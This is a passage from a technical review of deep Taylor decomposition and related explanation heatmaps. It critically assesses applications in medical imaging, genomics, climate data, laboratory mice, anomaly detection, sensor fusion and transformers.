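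A heatmap can still help. In one example, the network confidently diagnosed age-related macular degeneration from a scan labelled as a macular hole. The heatmap highlighted deposits in the macula more than the hole, and the researchers thought the patient might have both conditions. A doctor who saw only the predicted label might have dismissed it as an error.

### Can people predict what the network will do?

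Another way to evaluate heatmaps is to test whether they help people understand the network well enough to predict its answers. This compares people's predictions with the network's behaviour instead of relying on an expert's opinion of the picture. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tried this with 64 people who had a technical background but not necessarily expertise in machine learning.

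The participants had to predict whether a version of VGG-16 would report a cat in seven photographs and a horse in another seven. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples along with the network's results. Half also saw heatmaps for the examples, but never for the photograph itself. Participants earned a bonus of 50 pence for each correct prediction.

People predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly with heatmaps and 55.1% without them. The difference is less than one photograph out of 14 and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, sometimes wrongly, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%.

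Errors were the hardest to foresee. Across all participants, with and without heatmaps, the results were:

| What the network did | Correct predictions by participants |
|---|---|
| Correctly reported the animal | 79.4% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 46.9% |
| Missed an animal that was there | 36.7% |

Participants expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on 42.9% of these deliberately difficult photographs. The heatmaps didn't change how confident participants were in their predictions.

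The heatmaps did influence what people noticed. When participants who saw heatmaps listed the features they thought the network relied on, 83.9% were things a heatmap can highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% in the group without heatmaps. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that this may draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as contrast or lighting. They also found heatmaps nearly useless when the network had missed an animal, since these usually showed very little evidence and a heatmap can't easily highlight a feature the network failed to find.

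The experiment used LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, so it didn't test deep Taylor decomposition directly, but a positive heatmap has the same difficulty with missing evidence. Clinicians' approval of a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that they could predict when the network will fail.

### Using the heatmaps to train a brain scan classifier

In *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022) used deep Taylor decomposition to change what a network learned. They wanted to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They had 264 scans from 128 patients and 378 from 290 controls of similar age.

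An MRI scan consists of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels, so the researchers extended the method's existing code to three dimensions. They also designed the network to suit the explanation method, keeping all biases at zero or below and replacing max pooling with convolutions that move two voxels at a time.

For an ordinary network trained on whole-head scans, the heatmaps showed the most relevance in the scalp and skull. A common remedy is skull-stripping, in which software removes everything but the brain. With stripped scans, the most relevant voxels lay along the brain's outer surface, where the software had created new edges.

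Their alternative, called Graz+, left the skull in the scan but rewarded the network for placing relevance inside the brain. During training, the computer made a deep Taylor heatmap of each scan and added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −Σ_p M_p R_p − Σ_c y_c log ŷ_c

Here R_p is the relevance of voxel p, and M_p is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside. The second sum is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, where y_c is 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for the other, and ŷ_c is the predicted probability. If the relevances add up to 1 and 40% of the total is inside the brain, the first term is −0.4. Raising that share to 90% lowers the term to −0.9. Because conservation fixes the total, the network can increase the relevance inside the brain only by reducing it outside.

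The researchers trained nine kinds of model, one for each combination of three ways of handling the skull and three ways of aligning the scans to a standard brain. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on patients and the accuracy on controls.

| Alignment | Whole head | Skull-stripped | Whole head with Graz+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Linear | 74.3% | 79.5% | 86.2% |
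| Nonlinear | 77.6% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

Graz+ was the most accurate in every row. Its relevance was concentrated in deep tissue next to the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, which often enlarge in Alzheimer's disease. The relevance was also less spread out. The top 10% of voxels accounted for about 75% of it, compared with 20% for ordinary whole-head networks and 35% for skull-stripped ones.

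The gains are encouraging but uncertain, because results varied by several percentage points between the five parts of the data used in turn for validation, and there was no separate test set. A much simpler model, logistic regression on the volumes of the brain, its grey matter and the ventricles, reached 82.0%, about as good as the best network without Graz+.

The new heatmaps are also weaker evidence about the network than the old ones. The training rewarded relevance inside the brain, so finding it there mainly confirms that the training worked. As the examples of equivalent networks showed, relevance can move without changing the predictions. One could test whether the network ignores the skull by altering the skull in the scans and checking whether the diagnosis changes. The concentration near the ventricles is more informative, because the mask covered the whole brain and didn't favour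 that region. Even so, Tinauer and colleagues couldn't determine which tissue changes the network was responding to.

### The claim that the method passes sanity checks

Tinauer and colleagues recognised that a heatmap should depend on the network and its training. They wrote that deep Taylor decomposition "was shown to pass the sanity checks", but the source they cite doesn't support this.

Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed an extra step called competition in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. It computes a heatmap for every class and compares them pixel by pixel. A pixel with positive relevance for the chosen class keeps its value only if that value is higher than for every other class, and a pixel with negative relevance keeps its value only if it is lower. All other pixels become zero.

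Gupta and Arora tested competition on gradient × input and LRP, not on deep Taylor decomposition. After they randomised several blocks of VGG-16, LRP heatmaps of a photograph still showed the outline of a bird, and adding competition removed much of the bird. The brain study describes the ordinary z+-rule, without competition.

Adding the step might not help much. Suppose the deep Taylor heatmaps for two classes have the same pattern but totals of 6 and 3. The first class then has twice as much relevance at every pixel, so it keeps its entire heatmap. If the weights in the last layer were random, whichever class had the highest score would still keep its entire heatmap.

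The same passage cites the 2020 study by Sixt and colleagues for the claim that lower layers may lose influence on the heatmap, but that study found this problem in the upper layers.

The brain results show that the heatmaps depend somewhat on training. When the researchers changed the loss, relevance moved from the skull to deep brain tissue, even though the scans still included the skull. But training changes the lower layers too, so this shift doesn't show that the heatmaps reflect how the final layers reach a diagnosis.

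Rahman and colleagues, who surveyed about 409 neuroimaging studies from 2017 to 2025, observe that researchers in the field often choose explanation methods without considering the methods' limitations.

### Black-and-white brain scans

A later study by members of the same group checked the heatmaps against a separate experiment. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 controls, and explained their networks with the z+-rule.

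They also turned the scans into pure black and white, using three brightness thresholds. This removes the differences in shade between grey and white matter but keeps the shapes. Average accuracies were as follows:

| Scans | Original shades | Black and white, from lowest to highest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.1% | 62.5%, 72.7%, 78.0% |
| Skull-stripped | 81.6% | 78.1%, 79.6%, 81.6% |

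The skull-stripped scans worked just as well when converted to black and white at the highest threshold. Across the three thresholds, their heatmaps also resembled those for the original grayscale scans, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.58. For whole-head scans, the correlations with the same reference heatmaps were at most 0.23. Relevance in the skull-stripped scans fell mainly on the contours of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned a shortcut based on edges introduced by the skull-stripping software.

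The experiment is good evidence that the networks didn't need the texture of the tissue. It is weaker evidence that they relied on an artefact, because Alzheimer's shrinks the brain, so the brain's shape also contains real information about the disease. The researchers chose their thresholds to preserve signs of this shrinkage. The claim about software-made contours depends more on the heatmaps, and the z+-rule tends to highlight strong edges anyway. Comparing several skull-stripping programs on the same scans would help to show whether the networks relied on contours made by the software or on real differences in shape.

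### Skin images from ten people

Guimarães, Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Multiphoton Tomography*, applied the method to atopic dermatitis, an inflammatory skin disease. They used a laser technique that shows individual cells in living skin and records signs of their metabolism. A DenseNet pretrained on ImageNet correctly classified 97.0% of the image patches that contained living cells.

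The deep Taylor heatmaps highlighted one or a few cells in each image, especially bright areas of the cytoplasm that correspond to mitochondria. This agrees with earlier findings that mitochondria gather around the nucleus in inflamed skin. The researchers also added up relevance separately for the three input channels. Brightness and the average duration of the fluorescence contributed to almost all decisions, while the third channel, related to metabolism, mattered mostly in some of the healthy images.

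All 3,663 patches came from only ten people, six of them patients. The researchers were right to test the network each time on someone whose images were left out of training, but ten people are too few to establish how well it would work on others. The heatmaps are biologically plausible, but one would also expect the z+-rule to mark bright structures.

### Medical comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Deep Taylor decomposition still appears in medical research. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 systematic review, describes its use in a system that uses two neural networks to diagnose a jaw joint disorder from MRI scans. The review praises the method's mathematical basis but notes difficulties with choosing a root point and with networks that don't use ReLUs.

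Newer comparisons of other methods have also found that standards of quality can conflict. Yavari, Schmoll and colleagues (2026), in *Applicability study of AI attribution methods for ophthalmic image classification*, tested DeepLIFT and two newer methods on VGG-16 networks. Some of their retinal scans came from the same public collection as those in the clinicians' rating study. They measured how quickly the prediction changed when they added or removed the highest-ranked pixels, then examined the heatmaps for signs of disease. Heatmaps that scored well on the first test weren't necessarily clinically meaningful.

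They also found such scores less informative for healthy eyes. A disease may be visible in one spot, but confirming that an eye is healthy requires looking at the whole scan. The clinicians in the 2020 study rated heatmaps only for diseased eyes, so their ratings don't show how useful deep Taylor decomposition would be for the many healthy people in a screening programme.

Explanations can also vary between networks that perform equally well. *Signal or noise?* (2026) evaluates 12 attribution methods on networks trained on 873,710 recordings of heartbeats. Different methods often gave very different explanations. Even with the same method, explanations for networks that started from different random weights had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65 in most cases. A doctor could therefore see a different explanation after routine retraining, even if the diagnosis stayed the same.

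According to Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to give their users enough information to interpret the output and oversee the system, but it doesn't prescribe a method, so heatmaps aren't required. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study in which participants preferred simple binary feedback to heatmaps because the heatmaps often led to disagreement.

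## Use on genomes, climate data, sensors and anomaly detectors

Outside medicine, researchers sometimes have better ways to check a heatmap than asking an expert whether it looks right. A biologist can change one letter of a DNA sequence and run the network again, and a climate scientist may know exactly how the labels were calculated. The studies of DNA, ocean temperatures and mouse faces below all use the method's usual rules to explain ordinary classifiers, so their heatmaps contain only positive evidence.

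### DNA around splice junctions

Before a cell makes a protein, it copies the gene into RNA, cuts out stretches called introns and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. Each place where two exons meet is called a splice junction. Software finds candidate junctions by matching short RNA fragments to the genome, but many of the matches are accidental. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Discerning novel splice junctions derived from RNA-seq alignment*, trained a convolutional network called DeepSplice to separate real junctions from false ones.

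DeepSplice takes 120 nucleotides (letters of DNA) as input, 30 on each side of the intron's start and 30 on each side of its end. It correctly classified 95.6% of 106,786 test sequences. Half of these were junctions that a later version of a gene catalogue had added, and half were random false junctions.

In the heatmaps, the letters nearest the junction had the most relevance, and introns had more than exons. Relevance peaked on intron letters close to the pairs GT and AG, which mark the two ends of most introns. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a second data set, where every false site also contained GT or AG. Those pairs alone couldn't have distinguished true sites from false ones there, so it makes sense that the neighbouring letters mattered.

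The pattern fits what biologists know about splicing, but the agreement between data sets doesn't validate the heatmaps, since the same method produced both sets of heatmaps. A direct test would replace each letter with each of the three alternatives in turn and record the change in the score, which takes only 360 forward passes per junction. The paper's main text doesn't report such a test.

### Ocean temperatures

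Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, used a neural network to classify monthly maps of the sea surface as El Niño or La Niña, the warm and cold phases of a climate cycle in the tropical Pacific. The maps showed how much warmer or cooler the water was than normal. The network was not convolutional and had only two hidden layers of eight neurons each. It classified all 168 test maps correctly.

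The labels came from the average temperature anomaly in a box along the equator, between 170°W and 120°W, so the researchers knew roughly where the relevance should be. As expected, the relevance in the average El Niño heatmap was concentrated in the tropical Pacific, with a weaker patch in the North Pacific, where temperatures are known to vary with El Niño.

A better check used individual events. Some El Niños warm mainly the eastern Pacific and others the central Pacific, and three earlier studies had sorted past events into these types. Toms and colleagues compared the relevance at one point in each region and found that the relevance shifted with the type of event. The network was never given these types as labels, so the result is independent support.

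The heatmaps are less detailed than they look. Temperature anomalies have no fixed limits, so the researchers used the w²-rule in the first layer. As in the digit experiments, this rule makes every heatmap a mixture of fixed patterns, and here there were only eight. The researchers also penalised large weights during training to make the network use more of the map, which probably broadened the patches.

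They then trained networks to predict whether a place on the west coast of North America would be warmer or colder than normal. Predictions made 60 days ahead were right 67% of the time. The tropical Pacific had the most relevance at long lead times, while the North Pacific had the most when the network classified current temperatures. Earlier research had also found a separate influence from the North Pacific. A linear regression, which was slightly less accurate, still emphasised the tropics.

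Toms and colleagues chose well-studied patterns so that they could check the method's results against earlier studies before using it to discover new patterns. They also advise caution when a network predicts a quantity instead of a category, because users then want to know what lowered the prediction as well as what raised it.

### The faces of laboratory mice

Veterinarians can assess pain in mice with the Mouse Grimace Scale, which scores the eyes, nose, cheeks, ears and whiskers. Andresen, Wöllhaf and colleagues (2020) wanted to automate such assessments. In *Towards a fully automated surveillance of well-being status in laboratory mice*, they trained three networks on 18,273 cropped images of black mice to predict whether a mouse was showing the after-effects of anaesthesia or surgery. The best network was right on 88.5% of images across all treatments. For one injected anaesthetic,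 accuracy reached 98.9% when the researchers averaged the outputs for all images of a mouse from the same time point.

One study used deep Taylor decomposition to check that a network's predictions from images of mice didn't depend on food pellets, lighting or the holes punched in the ears to identify the mice. Most of the relevance was on the mouse, especially the outline of the ears, the eyes, the tip of the nose and the whiskers. Some heatmaps also marked the outline of the back, which changes when a mouse hunches.

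This partly matches the grimace scale, but the comparison was made by eye. It wasn't fully independent either, because the researchers had labelled whole time points as affected or unaffected largely by whether grimace scores were raised then. Ears and eyes also stand out in almost any picture of a mouse.

In two of the three networks, Andresen and colleagues kept the convolution layers as trained on ImageNet and trained only one new layer on top. If the heatmaps explain one of these two networks, they may mostly show what the ImageNet layers respond to, which is a general risk with transfer learning. Covering the ears or whiskers and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a more convincing test of whether the network relies on them.

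### Rewriting an anomaly detector as a network

A one-class model learns from normal examples only and flags whatever differs from them. One such model, the one-class support vector machine, keeps a selection of its training examples, called support vectors, and measures how similar a new input x is to each of them:

g(x) = Σ_j α_j exp(−‖x − u_j‖² / 2σ²)

Here u_j is a support vector, α_j is its weight, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A low g means that x is unusual. This model has no layers to pass relevance through, but Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, showed that it can be rewritten as a network with two layers. For the similarity function above, the procedure is as follows:

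1. Define the outlier score as o = −log g(x). Far from the data, g flattens out near zero, whereas o keeps growing with distance.
2. Let the first layer compute a distance to each support vector, h_j = ‖x − u_j‖² / 2σ² − log α_j.
3. Let the second layer compute o = −log Σ_j exp(−h_j). This equals the score in step 1 and acts as a soft minimum, so an input is an outlier only if it is far from every support vector.
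4. Divide the score among the support vectors by a Taylor expansion. The root point lowers every h_j by o, and support vector j receives R_j = p_j · o, where p_j = exp(−h_j) / Σ_j' exp(−h_j'). The nearest support vectors get most of the score.
5. Divide each support vector's relevance among the inputs in proportion to their squared differences from it:

R_i = Σ_j [(x_i − u_ij)² / ‖x − u_j‖²] · p_j · min(o, ‖x − u_j‖² / 2σ²)

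Step 5 uses integrated gradients instead of a Taylor expansion. The squared distance has zero slope at the support vector, so a first-order expansion there would give every input a relevance of zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by also using the slopes between the support vector and x.

Suppose the support vectors are (0, 0) and (4, 0), both with a weight of 0.5, and σ is 1. The input (1, 3) has an outlier score of 5.67. Step 4 assigns 98% of it to the nearer support vector, and step 5 assigns 0.54 to the first input and 4.47 to the second. The second input correctly gets most of the score, since its value is 3 and both support vectors have a 0 there. The remaining 0.66 comes from the constant log α_j and isn't assigned to any input, so conservation is only approximate.

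The method still assigns only positive relevance, because squared differences can't be negative. But it can assign relevance to an input for being absent. When Kauffmann and colleagues trained a model on neutral online comments and applied it to personal attacks, common words such as "the" received relevance if a comment lacked them. In one sarcastic comment, the most relevant word was "fantastic", because neutral comments rarely contain it.

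The explanations were tested on images whose abnormal parts were known. A normal image had a particular digit on the left and nothing on the right. When a digit was added on the right, the relevance fell mostly there, and when the left digit was also replaced, the relevance fell on both sides. A simpler model that treated each pixel separately largely missed the wrong digit on the left.

In another test, on small colour photographs, they removed each pixel's differences from the support vectors, starting with the pixels the method ranked most relevant. The outlier score fell faster than when they ranked pixels by sensitivity analysis, an edge detector or the squared difference from the nearest support vector. This supports the method, although the test removes the same differences that the method uses to assign relevance.

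### Explaining a failed reconstruction

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal data, it should reconstruct anomalies badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. Autoencoders also make errors at the edges of normal objects, so the error at each pixel doesn't reliably show which pixels are anomalous.

Kobayashi and colleagues pass the error back through the network instead. Their root point is a perfect reconstruction, where the error is zero. The slope of a squared error is also zero there, so they use the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which gives output i the relevance (x_i − x̂_i)² / m, where x̂_i is the reconstructed value and m the number of outputs. They then apply the z+-rule, with the w²-rule or the zB-rule in the first layer, so all relevance stays positive. The derivation treats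 the original input as a constant, although the error depends on it directly as well as through the reconstruction.

They tested a version for absolute errors on photographs of damaged objects in which the damage was already marked. The table gives average precision, which is 1 if every damaged pixel ranks above every intact one:

| Damage | Error at each pixel | Error passed back |
|---|---|---|
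| Misplaced transistor | 0.494 | 0.888 |
| Contaminated bottle | 0.148 | 0.369 |
| Hole in a hazelnut | 0.455 | 0.240 |
| Overall, ten types of damage | 0.298 | 0.328 |

Each method did better on five of the ten types. The overall lead depends on the misplaced transistor, because across the other nine types the simple error averages 0.28 and the new method averages 0.26.

The results were better on database logs. The researchers altered one feature of a normal record and checked whether the explanation ranked that feature highly. Using the simple error as the explanation worked well unless they chose the alteration so that the error showed up in other features. Their method worked in those cases too, about as well as SHAP, and ran at least a thousand times faster than SHAP.

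### Separating a car's sensors

Self-driving systems often combine cameras with radar or LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers. If the system misses a vehicle, engineers want to know which sensor was responsible. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* addresses this for networks that draw a map of the vehicles around a car. The method builds on deep Taylor decomposition but works forwards, splitting the output map by sensor:

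1. Run the network on all the sensors, and record which ReLU neurons are active and the statistics that some normalisation layers compute.
2. Freeze these settings, which makes the rest of the network linear.
3. Run the frozen network separately for each sensor's data and for the constants, such as biases. The resulting maps add up to the original output.

Suppose a neuron receives 3 from the camera, −1 from the radar and 1 from the constants, so its output is 3. The method keeps all three contributions with their signs. The explanation is therefore no longer limited to positive evidence, but engineers can see where data from one sensor counted against a detection that data from another supported.

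To test the separation, the researchers replaced one sensor's data with data from an unrelated moment. That sensor's map should then change, while the other sensor's map should stay the same. The table shows the correlation between the maps before and after:

| Sensors | Data replaced | Map of the replaced sensor | Map of the other sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | Radar | 0.05 | 1.00 |
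| Camera and radar | Camera | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores in the last column follow from the design. Once the settings are frozen, the camera's map is computed without the radar data, so replacing that data can't change the map. In the real network, different radar data would switch different neurons on and off, which would also change the camera's contribution. Without freezing, the correlations for the unreplaced sensor were only 0.76 for the camera and 0.22 for the radar.

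The map for the constants uses no sensor data, but it still shows some of the vehicles because the full scene determined which of the frozen neurons were active. Some information from the sensors therefore ends up in a part of the output that the method assigns to neither sensor.

### Attention and normalisation in transformers

Transformers, which now handle much of language and image processing, contain two kinds of layer that the original rules don't cover.

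Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation, it computes both from the current input. The activations 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become 1 and −1. Doubling the activations to 6 and 2 gives 1 and −1 again. In this example, the slopes of the outputs with respect to the activations are zero, so an expansion with the true slopes would pass nothing back.

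The usual solution is to treat the standard deviation as a constant. The first output is then 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1, with contributions of 1.5 and −0.5. The sensor method does this, and its developers report that earlier adaptations of LRP to transformers, including AttnLRP (2024), did too. Some of these adaptations spread the bias evenly over the inputs, while AttnLRP leaves it out because redistributing it had caused numerical problems.

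The z+-rule is still unsuitable because layer normalisation routinely produces negative activations. A negative activation with a positive weight would receive negative relevance if the other contributions outweighed it.

The problem of f = x · y recurs in attention layers. They compute weighted averages of values from different parts of the input, and both the weights and the values depend on the input. Suppose the two factors are 2 + 1 and 3 + 1, where the first number in each comes from the camera and the second from the radar. The product is 12, of which 6 comes from the camera alone (2 × 3) and 1 from the radar alone (1 × 1). The other 5 comes from multiplying camera numbers by radar numbers (2 × 1 + 1 × 3), and *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* assigns it to the constants.

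The softmax that produces the attention weights is treated like an activation function, with the ratio of output to input held constant. This is a problem when an input is close to zero, because the output is not close to zero and the ratio becomes very large.

In the replacement test on a network that combines camera and radar by attention, the radar's correlation was 0.06 when the radar data changed, and the camera's was 0.16 when the camera data changed. Both were 1.00 when the other sensor's data changed. The results were nearly the same without attention, but the test doesn't measure how much of the prediction is in the mixed terms. The researchers leave those terms to future work, though they may be what engineers most need to understand in a network designed to combine sensors.
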